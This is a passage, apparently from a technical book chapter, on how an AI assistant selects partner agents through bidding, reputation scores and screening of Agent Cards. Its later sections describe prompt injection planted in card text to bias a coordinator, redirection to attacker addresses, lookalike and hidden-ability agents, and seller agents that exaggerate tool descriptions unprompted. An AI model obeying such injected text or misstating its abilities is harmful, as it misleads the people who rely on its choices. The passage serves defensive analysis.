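A team can also use questions with known answers to choose partners without training a router. In *Team of Thoughts*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested seven language models as coordinators and kept the one that best combined the others' answers. Each partner then reviewed its own attempts at sample questions alongside the correct answers and wrote a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. Unlike the interviews and predictions described earlier, these profiles were based on actual results. The coordinator read them when it chose partners.

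Being good at a task didn't make a model good at coordinating others. Qwen3-VL solved 83% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination alone, but averaged only 27% as the coordinator in calibration. Part of the reason may be that each coordinator had a budget of two or three cents, which buys fewer tokens from an expensive model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% with three cents and 47% with two.

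With the calibrated coordinator, the full system solved 96.7% of the 2024 examination problems, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote, a difference of one problem out of 30. The profiles made a similarly small difference. When the coordinator could call up to two partners, it solved 93.3% of the problems with the profiles and 90% when it picked partners at random. On a programming test, the figures were 83.3% and 82.3%. Wong and colleagues also used the 2024 examination to select the coordinator, which may have inflated the final score. On the 2025 examination, the system, the majority vote and the model DeepSeek-V3.2 alone all scored 90%.

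### Announce, bid, award, report

Model judgement and routers both rely on the information the coordinator has about the candidates. But an agent's owner has information the coordinator lacks, such as how busy the agent is now and what it costs to run. Bidding lets the coordinator collect this information when it needs it.

The computer scientist Reid Smith described the standard procedure, the Contract Net Protocol, in 1980. For the flood search it would work as follows:

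1. **Announce.** The assistant sends out a short description of the subtask, the conditions an agent must meet to take part, the details a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each agent decides whether it wants the job. An interested one might reply that its records start in 1975, that it charges $5 and that it can finish in three minutes.
3. **Award.** When the deadline has passed, the assistant compares the bids and gives the job to one agent.
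4. **Report.** The winner sends progress reports and then the result. It can also announce part of the job to other agents and become a coordinator itself.

This fills a gap in A2A, whose Agent Cards have no standard field for price or speed. An open announcement would reveal the supplier review as widely as a blackboard does. But Smith's protocol also lets the coordinator address selected agents, so the assistant could announce the job only to its shortlist.

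Smith designed the protocol for computers that worked together on one problem, such as tracking vehicles with a network of sensors. Those computers had no reason to misstate their abilities, but agents in an open pool do, so the rules for awarding and paying for work matter much more.

### Honest prices

If the lowest bid wins and the coordinator pays that amount, every agent has a reason to bid above its costs. The second-price rule, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, removes this reason by having the coordinator pay the winner the second-lowest bid.

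Suppose a flood agent's costs are $4 and the lowest rival bid is $5. If the agent bids $4, it wins and gets $5. Bidding $4.50 would also bring $5, and bidding $6 would lose the job. If the lowest rival bid is $3, a bid of $4 loses. The agent could win by bidding $2, but it would get $3 and lose $1 on the job. Its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it gets, so it can't do better than bid its true costs.

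The rule works only if the bidders compete. Suppose three agents have costs of $4, $5 and $9, and one owner secretly runs the two cheapest. That owner can have the $5 agent bid $10, which raises the payment from $5 to $9. In an open pool, the coordinator may not be able to tell that the two agents have the same owner. The bidders also have to trust the coordinator to report the second-lowest bid correctly.

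### Exaggerated quality

The cheapest flood search is little use if the records are wrong. A coordinator can account for quality by multiplying the value of a successful result by the chance of success, then subtracting the price. In this example, a successful result is worth $20 to the company.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed chance of success | 95% | 80% |
| Actual chance of success | 60% | 80% |
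| Price | $6 | $5 |
| Expected gain according to the claims | 0.95 × 20 − 6 = $13 | 0.80 × 20 − 5 = $11 |
| Actual expected gain | 0.60 × 20 − 6 = $6 | 0.80 × 20 − 5 = $11 |

The coordinator picks A and gives up $5 on average. A second-price rule would make this worse, because the coordinator would raise A's payment until its score tied with B's. That happens at $8, since 0.95 × 20 − 8 = 11. A would then earn an extra $2 from its exaggeration, and the company would be left with an expected gain of $4. The rule encourages agents to bid their true costs because a false bid can't improve the price they get. But an agent can still raise its price by exaggerating its quality, and it loses nothing when the claim turns out to be wrong.

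### Paying only for success

The coordinator can make exaggeration costly by paying only when the work succeeds. If a job costs each agent $4, A needs $4 / 0.60 = $6.67 per success to break even, and B needs $4 / 0.80 = $5. A would lose money at its old price of $6, which would bring in $3.60 per job on average.

The coordinator must also stop scoring the agents on their claims. If it doesn't, A still wins at $6.67, because A's score is 0.95 × (20 − 6.67) = $12.67 and B's is 0.80 × (20 − 5) = $12. If the coordinator instead chooses the lowest price per success, B gets the job.

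That rule can also pick the wrong agent. Suppose agent C succeeds 30% of the time and has costs of $1. It needs $3.33 per success to break even, so it underbids B. At these prices the company gains an average of 0.30 × (20 − 3.33) = $5 from C and $12 from B. The company pays nothing when an agent fails, but it still misses the value of successful work.

The coordinator can solve this by requiring a deposit. It promises the full $20 for success and asks how much each agent would pay in advance for the chance to earn it. An honest agent offers its expected income minus its costs, which is $8 for A, $12 for B and $5 for C. B wins with the highest offer but, under the second-price rule, pays the second-highest, $8. Before costs, B gains $12 if it succeeds and loses $8 if it fails. After costs, it makes an average profit of $4. To win, A would have to offer more than $12. It would then pay $12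 for an expected income of $12 and lose its $4 in costs. No agent can gain by misstating its costs or its quality.

The company ends up with $8 whether or not B succeeds, so the risk has moved to B's owner. A small owner may not want to risk $8 to make $4. The scheme also needs a test of success that both sides accept. Otherwise, a dishonest coordinator could use the flood records, declare them wrong and keep the deposit.

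Overconfidence is a problem even if everyone is honest. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro expected a 99% success rate and achieved 22%. If each attempt cost $4, an equally overconfident agent would ask for $4.04 per success when it needed $18.18 to break even. An auction would tend to pick the most overconfident agent, at least until its owner responded to the losses by bidding higher.

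### What happens when models trade

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put language models on both sides of a simulated market. Most of the team works at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 assistants acted for customers and 300 agents acted for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, send them messages, receive offers and pay for one. A customer might want a plate of flautas (rolled, fried tortillas) at a restaurant with live music. An offer counted as suitable only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was

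*V* × *F* − *P*.

Here *V* is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if the offer is suitable and 0 if not, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $10 on average, the customer gains $11 from a suitable $9 offer but loses $9 on the same meal without live music.

When the assistants started with the three businesses that fitted best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Going from three search results to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. The losses from longer lists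 are another reason to keep the shortlist short.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model had a severe bias towards the first offer, which gave businesses a 10 to 30 times greater advantage for replying quickly than for offering better quality. They suspect that this bias partly explains why long lists did harm. An assistant that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable offer first. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes the researchers as saying some models also had "systematic preferences based on where businesses appeared in search results".

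In the personality experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no sign of favouring any list position, but its preferences were so strong that position had little chance to matter. The models in the market study are all at least a year old, and newer ones may wait longer before choosing. The market was also artificial, with invented businesses and customers who wanted a meal or a repair.

The first-offer bias would be a problem for the flood search because the company wants an agent that first checks whether its archive covers the site, and an agent that answers from memory can make an offer sooner. The Contract Net deadline prevents this if the assistant holds every bid until the deadline and then compares them together. Showing the bids to the model several times in random order, and taking the agent it picks most often, would also reduce any effect of position.

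Waiting for bids doesn't have to delay the answer. In the earlier example, the flood search takes 5 minutes less than the translation and debt calculation, so the assistant can spend those 5 minutes collecting bids for the search and still have the flood records by the time the debt figure is ready.

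## Learning from past results through trust and reputation

Each job the company's assistant hands out gives it some evidence about the partner that did the work. If the assistant keeps these results, it can use them to choose a partner the next time it needs a flood search or a translation. It will have no history with most agents in an open pool, so it may also check how they performed for others.

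### The coordinator's own record

Suppose that the assistant can tell good results from bad ones and counts both for each partner. The plain share of successes would rank an agent with two good results out of two above an agent with nine out of ten. The usual correction is to estimate the chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

| Record | Share of successes | Estimate | Standard deviation |
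|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs yet | None | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The formula assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first job. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the probability of a success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. The estimate is the average of this beta distribution, and the standard deviation shows roughly how far the true rate may be from the estimate.

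A coordinator that knows how often agents in the pool succeed can give new agents a more accurate starting score. In the earlier example, a flood agent picked at random succeeded 66% of the time, so replacing the 1 in the formula with 1.32 would start every new flood agent at 0.66.

In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail built a reputation system based on the beta distribution. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation between language models, adapts this system by having each model count how the others behaved and using ordinary code to do the arithmetic. The code applies the formula consistently, but it can't correct a model's counting errors.

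Old results become misleading if an agent's owner replaces the model behind the same address. To allow for this, a coordinator can multiply its counts of successes and failures by a forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1, before adding each new result. Suppose a translator succeeds 50 times in a row and then, after a change of model, fails 5 times. Its estimated chance of success is still 0.89 without forgetting, but drops to 0.57 with a factor of 0.9.

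The drawback is that the coordinator never becomes very sure of any partner. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can't add up to more than 10, so even a perfect partner's score stays below 11/12, or about 0.92. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a moving average, which also gives old results less weight. But a moving average by itself doesn't show whether a score comes from two jobs or two hundred.

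### Giving newcomers a chance

If the assistant always hires the agent with the highest estimated success rate, it will keep choosing the one at 0.83 and never find out that a newcomer succeeds 95% of the time. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull.

One solution, Thompson sampling, is to draw a random success rate from each agent's beta distribution and hire the agent with the highest draw. An agent with nine successes out of ten would lose to a newcomer one time in six, and to an agent with two out of two about 40% of the time. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the better agent wins more often.

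This works badly when the pool contains many newcomers. With ten newcomers, at least one beats the experienced agent's draw 74% of the time, and with a hundred, 99% of the time. An owner could therefore get plenty of work by registering many new agents. The assistant would do better to reserve a fixed share of its jobs for newcomers, such as one in twenty, and to choose jobs where a failure would do little harm. If it doesn't expect to need another flood search, it has no reason to explore at all.

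### Choosing a model for each step

*Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong, 2025) extends the bandit approach to tasks in which each subtask uses the previous one's output, so the choices of model affect each other. In one test, a specialised medical model diagnosed 42% of patients correctly from full reports, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3. From summaries, the medical model got 38% and Llama 3.3 got 43%, so the best model for diagnosis depended on whether another model had summarised the report first.

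Their algorithm, Sequential Bandits, keeps a separate small neural network for each combination of subtask and model. For each task it works as follows:

1. The networks predict how well each available model would do the first subtask, and another model predicts the length of its reply, which determines the cost.
2. Each model gets the score *q* + *u* − *α*(*c* − *v*). Here *q* is the predicted quality, *c* is the predicted cost, and *α* sets how much cost matters. The bonuses *u* and *v* are larger when the predictions are less certain, so models with little history get a chance.
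3. The model with the highest score does the subtask, and its output becomes the input for the next one, where the algorithm chooses again.
4. After the last subtask, the algorithm compares its predictions with the actual quality and cost, and adjusts the networks of the models it used.

Atalar and colleagues also prove a guarantee about regret, the total value lost compared with an ideal policy that already knows each model's quality and cost. Regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. After a hundred times as many tasks, the total loss would be about ten times as large, and the average loss per task about a tenth as large. The proof assumes very wide networks, and that a small change in a prompt causes only a small change in quality, cost and output.

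The guarantee seems too strong for this algorithm. The ideal policy plans the whole sequence, while Sequential Bandits picks the model that looks best at each step. It could keep choosing the best summariser even if a slightly worse summary led to much better diagnoses, and the stated assumptions don't obviously rule this out.

On medical diagnosis, the algorithm's net reward (quality minus weighted cost) was 7.2% higher than that of the next best method. It was 7.3% higher on questions about telecommunications, but there the next best method was choosing at random, which beat the other bandit methods, so this result is weak evidence about the value of learning. Always using a model trained on telecommunications came last because of its high cost.

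In these tests, the choice was among a few known models, and an evaluator scored every step. The guarantee also applies to models whose ability is fixed. A coordinator that hires outside agents has fewer results to learn from, and the agents' owners can change them at any time. A simple count of past results with a forgetting factor may therefore work better for it.

### Weighing the reports of others

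The assistant can ask other coordinators about an agent it has never hired, but those witnesses may be careless or dishonest. Two systems from 2006 address this problem.

TRAVOS, by Teacy, Patel, Jennings and Luck, starts with the coordinator's own beta estimate and uses witness reports only if that estimate is too uncertain. It weights each report by how accurate similar reports from the same witness were in the past. Suppose a witness says that River Archive succeeded in 18 of 20 jobs. If other agents this witness rated as highly went on to do well for the coordinator, the report gets nearly full weight. If they often failed, TRAVOS moves the report's average and standard deviation towards those of an unknown agent. At an accuracy weight of 0.2, the reported average drops from 0.86 to 0.57, and the 20 jobs count for about as much as one of the coordinator's own jobs with River Archive.

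In simulations with witnesses who lied or made errors, TRAVOS generally estimated reliability more accurately than a beta reputation system that discarded reports far from the majority view. TRAVOS can work when most witnesses are dishonest, but only if it has a history with each of them. A company that has just started hiring outside agents has no history with partners or witnesses, so it can't judge either.

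FIRE, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, combines four sources of evidence about a candidate: the coordinator's own experience, rules about the candidate's role, witness reports, and references that the candidate collects from former clients. It gives recent ratings more weight. In simulations, agents that used FIRE chose more profitable partners than agents that used the alternatives, and they adapted when providers' behaviour changed. References help the coordinator judge strangers because the candidate supplies them itself, but it can leave out the bad ones. FIRE originally assumed that witnesses were honest. In related work, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt compared each witness's ratings with the coordinator's own later experience and gave less weight to witnesses who had been wrong.

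*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models in a system called RAPS. Each agent uses beta distributions to estimate how well the other agents work and how far it can trust their reports about others. A forgetting factor gives older evidence less weight. Before using a report, an agent divides the difference between the reported estimate and its own by their combined standard deviation. If the result is above a set limit, it treats the report as suspect.

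This test protects agents that the coordinator already knows. With a limit of 2, for example, if the coordinator has seen an agent succeed in nine of ten jobs and a witness reports two successes in twenty, the result is 5.5 and the report is rejected. But the coordinator's estimate for a stranger is so uncertain that the result can never exceed 1.73, so every report about a stranger would pass, however false. RAPS gives accepted reports a reduced weight, but a liar can make up for that by claiming more jobs. Capping each witness's contribution would help.

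Li and colleagues tested RAPS on multiple-choice questions with agents told to give misleading reasoning.

| Truthful and misleading agents | Correct without reputation | Correct with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 and 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 and 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

These are large gains, but the conditions were favourable. The model that judged each agent's contribution was the same one the agents ran on. Working alone, that model answered 82% to 84% of the questions correctly, so it could often recognise a wrong answer. The assistant can't judge flood records this way because it has no records of its own. Misleading reasoning is also a different attack from lying about another agent's record. As printed, one of the formulas favours the witnesses whose reports failed the test most often, presumably by mistake.

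*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has agents rate each other's work and gives more weight to raters with a good reputation. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and a rater's weight is proportional to *e* raised to that number, so the most trusted rater counts only 2.7 times as much as the least trusted, at most. Three raters with a reputation of 0 could therefore outvote one with a reputation of 1.

With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9% of its programming tasks and the next best system solved 88.3%. All the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-R1, instructed to act with low, medium or high ability. Low ability meant being "mostly incorrect", so the bad agents were probably easier to spot than a real agent that makes occasional mistakes. The penalty formula as printed deducts more reputation for a failed answer with a higher score, although the text describes the opposite.

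### Many names and new names

An owner who can create fake witnesses can use them instead of persuading real ones to lie. If ten fake coordinators each report 20 successes in 20 jobs, a system that simply adds up reports will rate a new agent at 0.995. The same ten could ruin a competitor's reputation by reporting failures.

In 2002, John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. He showed that a system can't rule it out under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. One countermeasure is to make every participant solve a computing puzzle at the same time, which limits how many identities one machine can maintain. But an attacker with a hundred times an ordinary participant's computing power can still pass as a hundred participants. A signed Agent Card doesn't prevent the attack either, since one owner can sign any number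 of cards with different keys.

An agent can also escape its record by taking a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. Under the beta formula, an agent with more failures than successes has an estimate below 0.50, and it can return to 0.50 by registering again under a new name. Starting newcomers at zero would remove that incentive, but then nobody would hire an honest newcomer.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random many times, can change their names for free, and sometimes make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then has to accept that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this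 one. Honest newcomers are also treated poorly, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

For agents, the dues could be a period of discounted or unpaid work. Suppose a translator could make $8 by selling what it learned about the supplier review. If starting over costs it less than $8 in lost income, it profits by cheating and rejoining. Doing nine jobs at $1 below the normal price would cost it $9, which is enough to deter it.

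Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers immediately but keeps out participants who expect to earn little. Another option is giving each participant one free name that it can't replace. Someone must then check who has already received a name, but cryptography can keep secret which name each participant has.

### Ratings on public blockchains

*ERC-8004* is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in August 2025 so that A2A agents from different organisations could trust each other. The standard has one registry for identities, one for client feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work.

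In that first draft, an agent had to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. In the version that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, any account can rate an agent without authorisation or proof of having used it, unless the account belongs to the agent's registered owner or operator. An owner can get around that exception by opening another account. The draft's rule wouldn't have stopped an owner from authorising fake clients, but it would have kept out complaints from strangers.

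Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers with suspicious shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
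| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues suspected that reviewers were connected if the first money in their accounts came from the same source. This isn't proof, since unrelated people may get their first coins from the same exchange or platform, so the percentages could be too high. But the ratings also suggest automation. Some groups of reviewers gave long lists of agents the same few scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

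At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind that agents there usually accept. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found that ratings of the first 10,000 agents were similarly concentrated, with one account posting 645 of the 980. That account may have been a monitoring service, since many early ratings recorded only whether an agent was online.

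The ratings are hard to compare because they use different scales and measure different things. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, hundreds of entries record revenue, with values up to about 5,000. The registry's summary function takes a plain average of whatever ratings the caller selects, with almost no limit on how large or small a rating can be. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

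Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this but not the slower attack. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, an owner needs

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 70 would need 20 more to reach 90, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the typical one needs only a single extra rating of 100.

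Attackers have had little to gain from manipulating ratings so far. The typical agent on Base for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received 70 cents in total, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating. The study shows that manipulation is cheap and probably common, but it doesn't measure whether manipulation has led anyone to hire a bad agent.

### Repairs that nobody has tested

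Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a cap on each reviewer's influence, and using the median rating instead of the average. They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task, and reviewers with the same source of funds to count as one reviewer. They didn't build or test these changes.

Using the median rating wouldn't be enough by itself, because an attacker needs only about half the ratings to control it, and suspicious reviewers posted 96% of ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base. Owners can also get around proof of payment by paying their own agents from another account, which loses them only the transaction fee. The strongest proposal is to make influence expensive, for example by requiring reviewers to put up a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows their rating was false.

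In the online discussion of the standard, *ERC-8004*, one contributor argues that a deposit gives too little security for most uses unless there is a way to verify work and resolve disputes. The standard's third registry was meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed public deployment of it.

Ethereum's *ERC-8107* proposes a different kind of record, in which agents endorse other agents they trust and mark those they refuse to rely on. A coordinator's own refusal overrides other agents' endorsements. This record suits an open pool of agents better than a public average rating, because a thousand fake agents can endorse each other without affecting a coordinator that trusts none of them. The coordinator still needs a few reliable contacts to begin with.

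### When a good record doesn't carry over

A translator with 48 successes in 50 jobs has an estimate of 0.94. That is little evidence that it can calculate a debt ratio, and if most of the jobs were short letters, it may not even be much evidence that it can translate financial filings. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes the reliability of language-model agents as highly dependent on context. *DART* (2026) accordingly keeps each agent's general reputation separate from a profile of its skills in different fields.

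If the coordinator keeps a separate record for each kind of work, thirty jobs spread evenly over ten kinds leave only three results in each record. As a compromise, the coordinator can count a result from one kind of work as a small fraction of a result in another. If each translation counts as a twentieth of a debt calculation, the translator starts with a score of 0.76 for calculations, above a newcomer's 0.50 but well below its own score of 0.94 for translations. The right fraction depends on how similar the two kinds of work are, which the coordinator can learn only by watching agents do both.

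A good reputation earned on small jobs is also a poor predictor of honesty on large ones. An agent can do a hundred low-priced translations honestly, reach an estimate of 0.99, and then cheat on the first job where cheating is profitable. Until then, its record looks the same as an honest agent's. Suppose it makes $1 per job and has a 98% chance of getting another job after each one. Its future business is worth about $49, so it has no financial reason to protect its reputation by refusing a $500 offer for the company's confidential plans. A forgetting factor lowers the estimate only after the agent has cheated.

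An agent's owner could buy a good reputation instead of earning it, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its holder can transfer, and the ratings are attached to the identity. Many transfers are harmless, such as when a platform registers identities and hands them out to users. A coordinator can check the public ledger for a change of owner and ignore any earlier ratings.

Some betrayals, such as selling news of the supplier review, may never reach the record at all.

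## Manipulated descriptions and how they are screened

To choose an agent for the flood search, the company's assistant has its model read Agent Cards. Each card contains a name, a description and skills, all written in free text by the agent's owner. A language model can't reliably tell information it should evaluate from instructions it should follow, so an owner can try to steer the model through the card's text.

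Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. It can work through any web page or email, but agent cards are an especially direct route because a coordinator fetches them to decide which agent to hire, often with nobody reading them first. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates the attack on coordinators that put card text straight into the model's prompt. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar also used altered cards to redirect coordinators to an address that the attacker controlled, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed outside a test system.

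An owner can also mislead a coordinator without giving it any instructions. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares the Agent Card to a business card, since anyone can claim to be a doctor on one.

### Malicious owners and hijacked ones

A malicious owner registers a domain and publishes a card meant only to deceive. This costs little more than the domain and doesn't require breaking into anything.

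In the other case, an attacker breaks into an honest owner's site and replaces the card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this more serious because the attacker inherits the owner's reputation. If the company approved River Archive last year, its assistant will keep trusting that address. A signature would expose the new card only if the assistant already has River Archive's public key and the attacker hasn't stolen the private one.

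### What a manipulated card is for

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort card manipulation into ten kinds with three aims:

- **Biasing the choice.** The owner addresses instructions to the coordinator's model, makes unsupported claims to be the best, or tries to talk an automated reviewer into a favourable verdict.
- **Misstating abilities.** The owner lists skills that the agent lacks, skills that have nothing to do with its stated purpose, or skills that look harmless separately but are risky together.
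- **Evading checks.** The owner disguises characters, buries the important part in irrelevant text, gives a misleading address, or leaves fields missing or contradictory.

Some manipulated descriptions are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Most of the cards API Evangelist found had faults their owners probably didn't know about, so a missing field is poor evidence of an attack. Unsupported claims to be the best are also common in honest advertising.

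### How far wording can shift a choice

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, duplicated the card of a flight-booking agent and changed one thing at a time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose an agent for 106 requests to book plane tickets.

| Difference between the two cards | Preferred card | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | Shorter name | 96.7% |
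| One card gave the same description three times over | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive and one negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions were similar in tone | More positive description | 84% |

The second result is the most worrying, because repeating a description adds no information. The remaining 10% of choices went to a general coordinating agent, so the agent with the normal description got no work. The preference for a positive description over a negative one is less surprising, since a negative description is a reason to choose another agent.

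These percentages probably overstate how easily wording could get an agent chosen over a better one. As in the personality experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, the candidates were otherwise the same, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every choice. Qiao and colleagues also don't mention shuffling the cards, so a card's position in the list may have contributed. Both models are now old.

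A larger experiment with skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load, found a smaller effect. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, added one sentence to the descriptions of 100 real skills and had four models choose between the original and altered versions of each. The models picked the altered version in 77.6% of trials, against 50% expected by chance.

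An attacker's skill also has to get onto the shortlist. When Saha and colleagues added a short text tuned to rank well in a search by meaning, the altered skill reached the top three in 56% of cases. Chance would have put it there about 15% of the time, since it was competing with the 20 leading skills in its category. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same malicious skill could get through the search and then win the final choice. It did so in 74% of trials on average without screening, and in 63% across four kinds of defence.

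### Lookalike cards and hidden abilities

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could find a genuine Agent Card among close copies. Overall, they picked a false card about 82% of the time.

That sounds like a serious failure of judgement, but it is close to what guessing would produce.

| False cards beside the genuine one | Model picked a false card | Random choice would pick one |
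|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Some copies differed from the original by a single character or a slightly different version number. A coordinator that has never seen the original can't know which version number is right. It needs a key or an address from a source it trusts. The test therefore shows that even a better model couldn't establish whose card it is by reading the card alone.

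Li and colleagues also placed an agent with hidden abilities in a team. Its card described only harmless functions, so checking the card alone would not have revealed that the agent did something else. The team never detected the mismatch, and its scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

### Exaggeration without an attacker

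Descriptions can also become misleading when nobody intends an attack. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets of ten real tools each, one for tools that collect data from Amazon and one for Instagram. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description every round. The seller's only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, acted as buyers and saw only the descriptions.

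Each buyer had to answer 360 questions on each platform, such as what a particular product's bestseller rank was. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew which choices would have succeeded.

Sellers running on each of the five models tested began to claim that their tools returned more types of data, including types the tools returned less than half the time. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers still found tools that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Amazon description contained 4.7 claims that contradicted the sample output the seller had seen. These sellers also copied each other's wording until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose largely by position in the list. The buyers' success rate fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon. A random choice on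 Amazon would succeed 28% of the time.

In a real market, buyers could also look at reviews, prices and past results, so the damage would probably be smaller. But an open pool of agents has the same basic weakness. If every flood agent's owner asks a model to improve its card, the cards may all end up offering "complete records since 1980", and the assistant won't be able to tell from them which archive is complete.

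### What the public cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for manipulation in cards already on the web. Their probe of 36.1 million domains, mentioned earlier, found 310 valid cards, and two people each labelled every card independently. They agreed on 300, and all ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing those ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious.

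The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Its description included ordinary marketing claims and an instruction for models to recommend the agent first. The instruction was an attempt to bias the choice, but that is much less serious than stealing data, and the owner may have considered it advertising.

The labels are based only on the text of the cards. Nobody tested whether the agents do good work or misuse what clients send them, so an agent's behavior may not match its "benign" or "malicious" label. Finding one malicious card in 310 is also weak evidence of how common such cards are, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 1.8%. Attackers have had little reason to write malicious cards, because so few coordinators use public cards to find unfamiliar agents.

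### How SECCARD screens a card

To catch manipulated cards before a coordinator uses them, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screen called SECCARD. It has one layer that checks the card's structure and two that examine its text:

1. **Structure.** A program checks that the file has the eight fields A2A requires and rejects it if any are missing. This mostly removes error pages and other files that aren't cards.
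2. **Fixed rules.** A second program converts disguised characters to ordinary ones, then looks for seven groups of warning signs. These include instruction-like wording, unsupported superlatives, suspicious addresses, very long descriptions, and skills that don't fit the agent's description. Each sign adds points. A total of 3 to 7 makes the card suspicious, and 8 or more makes it malicious.
3. **A model as judge.** A separate language model reads the parts of the card that could influence a coordinator and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. Markers around the card's text tell the judge not to trust it.

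The rules always give the same result for the same card, and prompt injection can't affect them because they don't use a model. But they can't detect whether a claim is deceptive in context. They rated the cryptocurrency card as only suspicious, while the model judges rated it as malicious.

The judge has no tools and no memory, so a card that takes control of it can't send data anywhere or affect the next card's review. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a successful injection against the judge is itself evidence of malicious intent. That evidence helps only if someone notices the injection, and an attacker who succeeds gets a verdict of "benign", which looks the same as an honest pass.

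The judge also reads at most 6 kilobytes of each card, which is enough to cover the full text of more than 95% of real cards. Rejecting longer cards or having the judge read them in parts would be safer. SECCARD leaves the coordinator to combine the verdicts and decide what to do with a suspicious card.

### How well the judges did

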